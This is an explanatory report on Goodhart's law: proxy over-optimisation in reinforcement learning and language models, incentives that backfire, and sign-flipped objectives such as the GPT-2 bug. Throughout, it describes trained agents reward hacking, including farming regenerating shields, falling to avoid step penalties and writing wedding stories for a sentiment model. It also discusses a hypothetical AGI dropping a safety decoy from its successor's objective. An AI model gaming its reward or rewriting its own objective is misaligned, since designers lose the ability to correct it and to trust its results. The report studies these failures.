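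"Strong" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used it for any case where the measure and the goal become negatively correlated at the top, including the bounded goal with power-law errors. The rest of this report uses it in a similarly broad sense. Optimising is guaranteed to do worse than a random pick only in the last row of the table.

### A recommender that shifts its users' tastes

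El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a small simulation in which the error comes from a feedback loop. An algorithm recommends content, represented by a number, and asks the user whether they would have liked a higher or a lower one. It then moves the number in that direction by ω/t, where t is the round and ω is a step size the designer chooses. The user's real preference is 0.2, but they report a weighted average of 0.2 and everything shown so far. The designer's measure gives the 0.2 a weight of 50 when the correct weight is 5, so it underestimates how much the content changes the user.

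El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes at random and scored each over 100 rounds. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best step size by the measure, 0.19, scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal. The best by the goal, 0.31, scored 56,539 on the goal. Choosing by the measure therefore gave a goal score more than 98 per cent below the best available. They do not give the average score of all 100,000 step sizes, so it is unclear whether 986 is worse than a random pick.

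They don't offer this as compelling evidence about real recommenders, and the model is crude, but it shows a weakness in a common way of testing algorithms. A company that tests a recommender on last year's data holds the users fixed, so it can't observe errors that arise only when the recommender changes the users.

### Why the true return rises and then falls

Reinforcement learning changes a policy step by step instead of picking one from a list. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains what happens during training by representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, partly because no frequency can be negative. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the point as far as possible in the proxy's direction.

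Suppose a robot divides its time between idling, dusting and polishing. The owner values these at 0, 3 and 1 per hour, but the proxy rewards them at 0, 2 and 3. By the measure in the previous section, the angle between the two rewards is 60 degrees. The robot starts by choosing activities at random, so it spends a third of its time on each, and training then changes its behaviour in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest.

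| Stage of training | Idling, dusting, polishing | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| No idling left | 0%, 40%, 60% | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| End | 0%, 0%, 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At first the robot can raise both the proxy and true returns by idling less. When idling reaches zero, the path hits a face of the solid and has to turn. The robot can then raise the proxy only by replacing dusting with polishing, which the owner doesn't want. It ends up with a lower true return than at its random starting point, though still a higher one than if it idled all day. This fits the dividing line for selection, since the proxy overrates polishing, which is worth less than the average activity, and underrates dusting, which is worth the most.

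If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees and training starts in the interior of the solid, the true return must rise at first. Training then has to turn at each new face it reaches, and any turn may lead in a direction that lowers the true return. The risk grows with the angle and with the amount of optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small grids, trees and random environments, with proxies at various distances from the true reward, and the true return fell from its peak in 19.3 per cent of them. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks. The experiments do show that a rise followed by a fall is common, though not universal. The falls are measured from the peak, so a policy can lose a good deal of true return and still beat the policy that training started from.

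### What early stopping guarantees

If the damage comes late, an obvious remedy is to stop early. Karwowski and colleagues found a rule for when to stop that needs only the proxy and an upper limit θ on its angle from the true reward. Training should continue while

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) ≥ sin θ × (length of the proxy reward),

where both lengths are measured in the space of policies. A step with a steep enough proxy gain points so nearly in the proxy's direction that every reward within θ of the proxy must rise as well. Once the gain is shallower than this, at least one possible true reward would fall.

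For the polishing robot, the proxy reward has length 2.16 and sin 60° is 0.87, so the rule continues training only while the gain is at least their product, 1.87. The gain is 2.16 on the first stretch and 0.71 after the turn, so the rule stops training at the turn, where the true return peaks at 1.80.

The rule prevented a fall in all of their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any candidate reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the robot's owner had really valued polishing at 3 and dusting at 2, as the proxy did, stopping at the turn would have lowered the reward by 0.40 without preventing any fall.

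The guarantee also depends entirely on θ. An engineer who believed the proxy was within 15 degrees of the true reward would let the polishing robot carry on to the end. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements. That seems feasible in small environments, but the Mirage reward in the previous section showed that an estimated distance can be badly misleading when the data miss the one spot that matters.

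### How a KL penalty can fail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

Suppose a starting model's answers have a proxy error above t with probability t^−2.5. A new model copies it, except that with probability 10/t it gives an answer with an error of at least t, which raises the average score by about 10 or more. The new model's divergence from the starting model is about 0.12 for t = 1,000 and about 0.0002 for t = 1,000,000. Making the exploit rarer and more extreme can therefore keep the 10-point gain while making the penalty for divergence arbitrarily small. With exponential errors, which exceed t with probability e^−t, the divergence is about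 10 for both values of t, so the penalty works.

In the second heavy-tailed example, the new model behaves exactly like the starting model 99,999 times in 100,000, so its answers are no better than before. "Catastrophic Goodhart" is a rather dramatic name for this, because the true value again returns to about the starting model's level and falls below it only if the rare exploits are themselves very harmful. Kwa and colleagues also note that such a model is only one of many that score highly, and that whether training finds it depends on how training proceeds. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, they prove that loosening the penalty instead raises the true value without bound.

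Replacing KL with Rényi divergence can close the gap, because Rényi divergence gives a much larger penalty for making a rare answer many times likelier. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy score finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. In the paper's experiments, Rényi divergence also kept proxy and true reward closer together than KL did. The theorem covers only the proxy score, however, so it does not guarantee that the answers get better.

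### Over-optimisation curves in language models

Tracking true quality as optimisation proceeds requires far more judgements than people can supply, so researchers usually treat a large reward model, called the gold model, as the true objective and train smaller proxy models on its judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this method in 2023 and found that, as a policy is optimised against a proxy, the gold score first rises with the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and initial policies, then stalls or declines.

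Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to the same prompt. The peak gold score grew in line with √(log C), where C is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log C) by only about 40 per cent. This scaling implies that developers can safely let the KL divergence grow only in proportion to log C.

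The same law holds when someone uses a limited number of comparisons to pick among independent, normally distributed values. The close fit is therefore evidence, though weak, that picking the best of many answers resembles the mild, normal case more than the power-law one. It is weak because plain log C fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, and because the law describes the height of the peak, not how far the score drops afterwards.

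Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, measured the drop. They trained models to write stories. Each model wrote two versions, a judge model picked one, and training made the chosen version more likely. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes on Reddit. In eight matched pairs of runs, the gold rating fell from its peak to the end of training by an average of 60 Elo points with judges that answered directly and 130 with judges that reasoned first. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 130 means that the gold judge would prefer a story from the model at its peak to one from the end of training about 68 per cent of the time. In one run the rating fell from 803 to 501, which raises that figure to about 85 per cent.

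More optimisation sometimes helped in these experiments. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the term that holds the model near its starting point, the peak gold rating rose from 357 at the strongest setting to 1,122 at the weakest. Training with a more accurate judge did not always give better results. A judge that agreed with the gold model on 79.2 per cent of test pairs produced better writing models than a later version that agreed on 82.3 per cent.

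The gold judge is also a proxy. It matched the Reddit votes on 79 per cent of pairs of human stories, but that is little evidence of how well it judges machine-written ones. In one set of runs, 94 per cent of the stories opened with the same line when the gold rating peaked. Readers might well have tired of the repetition before then, so real quality may have peaked earlier than the rating.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a proof that an initial rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that pick among sampled answers. The proof can't apply to every kind of error, since independent normal errors never produce a decline. Both the curves and the theorem concern falls from a peak, so neither establishes that optimising does worse than not optimising at all.

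### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, called Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were approximately normal. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were also close to normal, but Starling's scores on such strings were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one was so improbable that a chatbot using it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from its normal behaviour by about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average score, whereas the exploit in the theorem gains a large score from a small divergence. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to construct heavy-tailed rewards for some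 of their experiments.

The available evidence suggests that the tails are light, at least for these models on this kind of text. But it covers scores rather than errors, which nobody can compute without knowing the true quality of each answer. It also doesn't cover agents that act in the world for long periods and change their surroundings, where feedback loops could produce much larger errors. Most importantly, a plot of the tails can't show whether errors tend to raise the scores of the worst answers, which determines whether over-optimisation only cancels the gains or does harm.

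*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. It also argues that no one can locate the turning point in advance. The second claim is largely right. In the examples above, the turning point ranged from the top 10 per cent to one in four million, depending on the tails, and the rule for early stopping depends on an angle. Designers seldom know either. The claim about the default is harder to accept, because the outcome falls below the baseline only if the errors favour bad options or the baseline is well above the average of the pool, and a measure can be imperfect without either being true. An engineer can look for such errors by collecting the highest-scoring outputs late in training and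 asking people to compare them with ordinary outputs from the starting model. If people consistently prefer the ordinary ones, training has already gone too far.

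## Which targets and incentives reliably bring about the opposite of their purpose?

With some targets and incentives, the easiest way to raise the measure also damages its purpose. Some of them leave out something that competes with what they measure, or pay people for each unit of a problem they remove. Others displace a motive that was working better, or make failure the easiest way to avoid a penalty. The outcome reverses even though the objective does not, since each rewards something the designer wanted, such as dead rats or a quick finish. We can often predict when this will happen.

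### When the target leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants several good things and a robot whose objective covers only some of them. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each one. The robot's proxy depends on only J of them (J < L) and rises with each of those. A resource constraint, C ≤ 0, limits the attributes overall. C also rises with each attribute, so reducing one frees resources for another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot changes the world gradually until its proxy is as high as it can go.

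Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a stable state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one, which would increase its proxy score. This happens even if the proxy doesn't reward lowering the omitted attribute itself.

This may not matter if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which optimising any such proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). This means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. When the condition does not hold, optimising some incomplete proxies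 is not guaranteed to reduce utility this far.

Suppose a farm's owner cares about the harvest h and the condition of the soil q, but pays the manager only for the harvest. The two compete for the same land, so h + q can be at most 2. The owner's utility is

U = 2 − e^(−h) − e^(−q),

which means that each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. Negative values of q stand for degraded soil.

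| Harvest | Soil | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.77 |
| 4 | −2 | −5.41 |
| 5 | −3 | −18.09 |

Paying for the harvest works well at first, when a little more harvest is worth about seven times as much to the owner as the soil it uses up. Beyond the second row, every further trade harms the owner. The amount of harm depends on how far the soil can deteriorate. If soil quality cannot go below 0, the owner ends up no worse off than at the start, but if it can reach −3, the result is a catastrophe. If the owner's utility were h + q, the manager could ruin the soil indefinitely and the extra harvest would always make up for it. The compactness condition excludes that case.

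Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares, C, can be at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. If these start at 1 and the other two at 7, utility is 16. It can rise as high as 20, when all four are at 5, but it ends at 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero. They fall no further because negative values would also increase C. Strictly, the example therefore breaks the theorem's assumption that C always rises with each attribute, and it can't produce the unlimited losses the theorem describes.

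One remedy in the model is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain on a suitable proxy would then be a real gain, but the robot would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Another is for the person to keep changing the target. For example, the farm's owner could pay for the harvest until it reaches 1 and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular changes can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and acts slowly enough for the person to respond. If it might waste resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Changing the target seems a sensible way to manage a farm, but the owner has to keep checking the soil, and things are often left out of a target because they are hard to measure.

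### Paying for each unit of a problem removed

When a target leaves out an attribute, that attribute suffers because it competes for resources with the ones that are measured. A bounty can do damage more directly, by making the problem worth producing. If a bounty pays p for each unit of a problem removed, people can profit by creating more of the problem whenever they can produce and remove another unit for less than p. A higher bounty encourages people to remove more of the existing problem, but it also makes it more likely that p exceeds the cost of producing and removing a new unit.

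In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi feared that rats in the city's new sewers would spread plague, and offered a few cents for each rat tail delivered to the police. *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Franceschini's interview with the historian Michael Vann, describes how Vann found about a hundred forms in a French archive that list the kills from April to July. Daily kills began at a few hundred, soon reached 7,000 to 14,000 on many days, and peaked above 20,000. After three months, officials discovered that people were farming rats, and were cutting off the tails and releasing the animals to breed. Paying for tails had made this easier, because a rat without a tail can still produce young with tails. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from elsewhere in northern Vietnam.

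Vann's account is good evidence of proxy gaming but weaker evidence of a reversal, because the forms list reported kills and don't show how many rats remained or how many there would have been without the bounty. The claim that Hanoi ended up with more rats is plausible but anecdotal.

In a famous story, the British in Delhi supposedly paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the breeders released them when the government stopped paying. Economists call such backfires the "cobra effect", but The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) found little historical evidence for the story. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the breeding rumour to an 1873 newspaper report about Madras, not Delhi. The Madras government was paying two annas for each venomous snake, and the monthly count had risen from 74 to 425,057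 in a year. The newspaper mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but said there was enough wild land to supply almost any number. The society, an Indian snake-rescue organisation, found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution.

Officials certainly believed the rumour that people bred snakes for the reward. In 1877 the Bombay government argued against higher rewards because they would encourage breeding, though it cited no case. In 1887 it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the rumour. The society's secretary, H. M. Phipson, called the idea "highly improbable" in a letter that the society printed as *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887). As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity. He thought the rumour came from people who collected wild eggs, hatched them and claimed the reward if the snakes were venomous, a practice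 he wanted the government to encourage. The rumour still survived twenty years later. Hansard's *HC Deb 15 April 1907 vol 172 c584* (1907) records a member of parliament asking whether the government would stop paying rewards, on the grounds that they led snake charmers to breed snakes. The minister replied that the sums were too small to worry about and did not address the claim about breeding.

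There are old sources for the rumour, but apparently none for the breeding or the release. It is also doubtful that breeding snakes would have been profitable. Joseph Fayrer, a medical adviser to the British government who supported bounties, wrote in 1891 that venomous snakes grow too slowly for breeding them ever to pay. Rats mature in a few months, so a bounty on rats is much more likely to exceed the cost of raising one.

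Carbon credits for destroying industrial waste gases provide far better evidence. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied four Russian plants that earned credits under the Joint Implementation scheme, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The scheme gave one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that a project kept out of the atmosphere (Yeo, 2015, *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*). A country that bought the credit could emit another tonne. The Russian plants produced HFC-23 and SF6 as waste. Over 20 years, a tonne of HFC-23 causes about 12,000 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of SF6 about 16,300 times as much. Schneider told Scientific American that a plant therefore received thousands of credits for every tonne it destroyed (*Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production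 of Greenhouse Gases*). The credits were worth more than it cost to destroy the gas.

The rate at which one plant generated waste SF6 during production rose from 2 per cent to 16.9 per cent after the plant began claiming carbon credits. According to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), waste gases increased at at least two plants without a matching increase in the main product, so higher sales do not explain the change. The timing also suggests that the credits were the cause. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three of the projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels.

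Although the plants destroyed the extra gas, total emissions rose because the countries that bought the credits cut their own emissions by less. Suppose a plant would release 2 units of gas without credits. With credits, it makes 16.9 units, destroys them all, and sells 16.9 units' worth of credits to countries that would otherwise have cut their own emissions by that amount. The plant's emissions fall by 2 units and the buyers' rise by 16.9, so total emissions are 14.9 units higher than they would have been without the scheme, which makes this an outcome reversal.

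The four plants received 54 million of the scheme's 863 million credits. In a wider study, Schneider, Kollmuss and their colleagues estimated that the whole scheme may have increased emissions by about 600 million tonnes. That figure covers both waste produced to earn credits and the many credits given to projects that would have gone ahead anyway. The researchers had serious doubts about more than 80 per cent of the credits from Russia and Ukraine, but rated 97 per cent of Germany's as sound. Host countries approved nearly all projects themselves, and Russia had little reason to be strict, because the collapse of Soviet industry had already put its emissions well below its target. A payment per unit of remedy doesn't have to backfire, because a regulator can limit credits to the amount of waste a plant produced before the scheme, which removes the profit from making more.

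### A fine that became a price

An incentive can also fail by weakening a motive that already worked. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports a 20-week study of how many parents arrived late to collect their children from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged 10 shekels, about $3, when a parent was more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level, while the four centres without a fine saw no such change. When the six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, lateness stayed high.

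The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. We can express this as a simple inequality. Before the fine, a parent comes late if the convenience is worth more than the guilt, g. With a fine f and a reduced guilt g′, the parent comes late if the convenience is worth more than f + g′. Lateness therefore increases if

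f < g − g′.

A small fine can do more harm than no fine, while a large one should still work.

Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Parents may not have known what the centres would do about persistent lateness, and learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. This would also explain why the effect lasted, since parents would still know this after the fine ended. The study can't easily separate the two explanations, but the reversal occurred whichever is correct. It is one of the best-measured reversals in this section, because the study had a comparison group and counted late parents before, during and after the fine, although it covered only ten centres in one city.

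### Penalties that make failure cheap

Designers of learning tasks often give an agent a small penalty for every step so that it will finish quickly. If the agent can also end the trial by failing, failing quickly may lead to a smaller total penalty than trying to complete the task.

Many simulated walking tasks have an exit of this kind. Dharna and colleagues explain that the simulator restarts the trial when the robot's torso drops too low, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without the restart, a robot that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the ground would be penalised for wasted energy, and the learning algorithm would count those penalties against the good steps as well.

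Suppose a walking robot gets 10 points for reaching a door and loses 0.1 for each step, and a fall ends the trial with no further penalty. A skilled walker reaches the door in 50 steps and scores 5. A beginner that wanders for 200 steps without arriving scores −20, but would score −0.1 by falling on the first step. Training may therefore settle on falling, even though walking would eventually score higher. If the penalty is 0.3 per step, the skilled walker scores −5, and falling immediately is the best policy. A better learning algorithm would learn to walk at the lower penalty but would still learn to fall at the higher one.

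In a story that spread on Chinese social media in 2021, students trained simulated wolves to catch sheep. The wolves earned 10 points for a catch and lost 1 for hitting a boulder and 0.1 for every second. They reportedly learned to run into the boulders. This is only an anecdote, but the arithmetic makes sense, because an unsuccessful chase of more than ten seconds loses more points than an immediate crash.

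### Additions that cannot change the best policy

Step penalties are one of many additions that designers make to a reward to speed up learning. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets in the boat race as another, which changed the best policy from finishing the course to circling. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that EPIC and STARC remove, never changes the best policy. They also proved that any other addition makes the wrong policy best for some combination of environment and original reward.

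The robot and the door show why the form matters. If Φ is minus the number of steps to the door and there is no discounting, the robot gains 1 for each step towards the door and loses 1 for each step away, so walking in a circle earns nothing overall. If the designer rewards steps towards the door but subtracts nothing for steps away, a circle with four steps towards the door and four away earns 4 points per lap. Ng and colleagues mention a simulated cyclist that was given a reward of this kind and rode in circles near its starting point.

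The theorem also explains what is wrong with the step penalty. With a discount factor γ below 1, a constant penalty c is potential-based if Φ is c/(1 − γ) in every state, so it doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends. If the trial can end, Φ has to be 0 afterwards, and the formula requires a final penalty of c/(1 − γ). This equals the discounted total of all the penalties the agent would have received by carrying on, which is 10 when c is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. If designers leave out the final penalty, the agent can reduce its total penalty by ending the trial early.

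Applying the charge to every ending would make the penalty harmless, but it would also remove the extra incentive to hurry. A designer who wants to keep that incentive can apply the charge only to falls, so that falling over is penalised as much as never arriving.

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, whether or not the designer wanted it. If a step penalty of 0.3 in the original reward makes falling the best policy, falling will still be best after shaping. Shaping also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, although a well-chosen potential can help an agent early in training by rewarding progress towards the door.

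### Trained systems that did the opposite

Several cases that Dharna and colleagues collected work like a bounty or a badly designed bonus. In one, agents controlling an army in the strategy game StarCraft II were supposed to defeat the enemy, and they earned reward for damaging enemy health or shields. Some enemy units had shields that grew back. The agents learned to spare these units instead of destroying them, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. Like the rat farmers, they kept the problem going because they were rewarded for each new instance of it. A potential-based reward would have subtracted points whenever the shields grew back, so repeating the cycle would have gained the agents nothing.

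Another agent played Pokémon Red, a game with a large world to explore, and earned a reward whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from those it had seen before. The reward helped it leave the first room, but it then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters produced new images without any need to travel, until its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new. Staying there was the opposite of the intended behaviour, but not clearly an outcome reversal, since without the reward the agent might never have left the room.

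In a third case, a program generated challenges for two learning agents. Its reward was the first agent's score minus the second's, which was meant to produce challenges difficult enough for the second agent to learn from but still possible. In a robotics task, the program instead appeared to apply stronger forces to the second agent and make things easier for the first. This widened the gap in scores, and training failed. The researchers never fully established how the program told the two agents apart.

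All three are anecdotes from researchers who saw the behaviour, and none includes a measured comparison with the same system trained without the faulty reward. They show that training can produce behaviour that works against the aim, but not how often this happens or how much worse the result is than doing nothing.

A team at OpenAI trained a language model too hard against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment, and the language model began to turn every story into a wedding party, whatever the opening. Usually it made the transition smoothly, but at least once it ended the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Paul Christiano, who led the work, suggested that the reward model was more confident about weddings than about other happy events, which made a wedding the highest-scoring continuation of any story. The language model had become useless for writing anything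 else, but its stories were still cheerful, whereas a reversed objective would have made them miserable.

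## What happens when the sign of an objective is flipped?

In 2019 a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model on a reversed objective, and the model learned to write the kind of fluent text its raters were supposed to mark lowest. Most sign errors have less striking results, such as nonsense or a system that does not work. A reversed objective steers a system towards harm only if the rest of the training still works and the original objective was accurate. For this reason, some writers on AI safety doubt that designers should give a powerful system a full account of human values.

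### The GPT-2 bug

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set out to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue book passages cheerfully. The model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote 24 more. Human raters compared continuations, and the team trained GPT-2 with the usual reward model and KL penalty. When training worked as intended, 5,000 comparisons were enough for raters to prefer the trained model to the original 88 per cent of the time.

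Raters had instructions to choose the most positive and happy continuation, and to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even when its tone was cheerful.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that a team member introduced while reorganising the code, which flipped the sign of the reward. A reversed reward alone would probably have led to nonsense, but the bug also reversed the KL penalty. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The account calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggests that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production, would have allowed a rater to halt the training.

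"Maximally bad" here means lowest by the raters' instructions, and most people could think of worse text than sexually explicit text. The model probably produced explicit text instead of sad text because the rule about explicit text was so clear. On ordinary continuations, two raters picked the same best one out of four only 38 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. The team also says that raters gave explicit text "very low ratings", but in the published experiments raters only picked the best of four. The bug may date from an earlier version of the project, in which raters gave marks from 1 to 10.

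### Which signs give gibberish

The intended training maximised

expected r − β × KL,

where r is the reward model's score. If we simply flip both signs, we get −r + β × KL, which pays the model for moving away from natural language. That cannot be what happened, since the model went on writing natural language. The reading that fits is that the bug reversed the whole expression and then reversed the KL term a second time, leaving

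−r − β × KL.

Ziegler and colleagues do not print the faulty code, but they say the model was still kept close to natural language, and only one of the possible sign reversals would have that effect.

A small example shows the effect of each sign. Suppose the original model writes ordinary text 79 per cent of the time, cheerful text 20 per cent and explicit text 1 per cent, and the reward model scores them 0, 2 and −3. Two nonsense strings each have a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model wrongly scores them 5 and −5. Let β be 0.5. When training subtracts the KL term, the best policy multiplies each text's original probability by e^(r/β), or by e^(−r/β) if the reward is reversed, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

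| Objective | How it could arise | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| r − β × KL | No error | 93% cheerful, 7% ordinary |
| −r − β × KL | Reversed labels for the reward model, or the double flip above | 84% explicit, 16% ordinary |
| r + β × KL | KL term reversed | Always the nonsense that scores 5 |
| −r + β × KL | Whole expression reversed | Always the nonsense that scores −5 |

Adding the KL term rewards a model for always writing one thing that the original model would almost never have written. The nonsense gets 10.4 points for divergence alone, while explicit text gets 2.3. The gap is far larger with real text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so always writing the least likely 24-token continuation gives a divergence of at least 260. The reward model's scores hardly matter next to that, because the team scaled them to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's text. For the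 sentiment task, the software also raised β automatically whenever the model moved too far from the original. With the KL sign reversed, a higher β would have pushed the model further away, and the software would have raised β again.

The strength of the penalty matters as well as its sign. With the reward reversed and the penalty intact, lowering β to 0.25 makes the output more than 99.9 per cent explicit, but at 0.1 the penalty is too weak and 98 per cent of the output is nonsense. Gibberish does not prove a sign error, because a weak or missing penalty can also cause it. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model with the correct sign and no penalty, it continued different openings with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which an automatic sentiment scorer rated 99.97 per cent positive.

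Sign errors are easy to make. The paper's formula for the reward model's loss, a quantity that training minimises, is missing a minus sign. Someone who followed it literally would train the reward model to prefer whatever the raters had rejected, and this single mistake would produce the result in the second row of the table. The team's code evidently had the minus sign, since raters liked the results.

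### A toxicity penalty turned into a reward

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes a deliberate reversal. Organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland had invited a drug-development company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how people might misuse its technology. The company's researchers wrote that the thought "had never previously struck" them. Their software proposed new molecules and penalised any that it predicted to be toxic. To prepare the talk, staff made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, though nobody made any of them.

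As with GPT-2, one component changed sign and the rest kept working. The company had presumably worked hard to predict toxicity so that it could avoid it, and that work was equally useful to anyone who wanted toxic molecules. If the predictions had been poor, the reversed software would have listed molecules that were toxic no more often than chance.

The same holds for any objective. If a proxy is at an angle θ to the true objective, its negation is at 180° − θ, so reversing a proxy does more harm the closer it is to the true objective. Almost all randomly chosen objectives are unrelated to the true one, and flipping their sign leaves them unrelated. Reversing the score in the boat race would produce a boat that avoids the targets, which is useless but not the worst possible way to race.

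The owner of the cleaning robot described earlier values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 3. If the robot has enough mud to spoil one room, the owner loses that room's value. A robot with the owner's exact values reversed will choose the kitchen, for a loss of 3. If the robot instead has the cruder objective of counting clean rooms, also reversed, spoiling any room scores the same. The average loss is then 1.83, the same as if the robot picked a room at random. To reliably choose the kitchen, the robot needs information about what the owner values.

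### Keeping a design away from its opposite

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article for the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues from this that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be far from any design that carries a hyperexistential risk. An AGI is a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. By a hyperexistential risk he means an AI whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Two designs are close if a simple accident would turn one into the other.

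If an AGI contains an exact statement of human values, V, a bug that flips one sign could make it maximise −V. Extortion could also lead to the pursuit of −V. If somebody can get what they want from the AGI by threatening it, their most effective threat is to bring about the outcome that V ranks worst.

Yudkowsky considers protecting the AGI with a decoy. Its designers would give it the objective

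U = V + W,

where W makes some harmless and otherwise pointless event count as the worst thing that could possibly happen. His example is a piece of paper with a particular string of characters written on it. If a cosmic ray then flipped the sign of U, the AGI would cover the universe with such pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. Extortionists would threaten to write on paper too. For this to work, W has to get worse with every sheet. Otherwise the reversed AGI could write one sheet and spend the rest of its resources on minimising V.

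He rejects the decoy because a capable AGI would remove it. Nobody would have a reason to write that string if W didn't make it matter. An AGI that wants to prevent the event can do so most reliably by leaving W out of its successor's objective, for much the same reason that its designers put W in. One possible fix is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would occasionally happen anyway, so that deleting W would not prevent it. The designers would then have to weight W so that the AGI used few resources to prevent the event and did not neglect everything else.

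The decoy also works only if the error reverses the whole of U, which seems to me another weakness at least as serious. If V alone changes sign, the AGI will minimise human values and still avoid the paper. In both of the real reversals above, only one term ended up reversed.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has suggested an objective that would lead an AGI to pursue the same outcome with either sign. Let G be a measure of how good the world is, between 0 and 1, and let X be a trivial switch that the AGI can set to 1 or −1. The objective is X × G. An AGI that maximises this sets X to 1 and one that minimises it sets X to −1, but both make G as large as possible. This protects against a flip in the sign of X × G, but not against a sign error in the calculation of G.

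### Leaving out the worst outcomes

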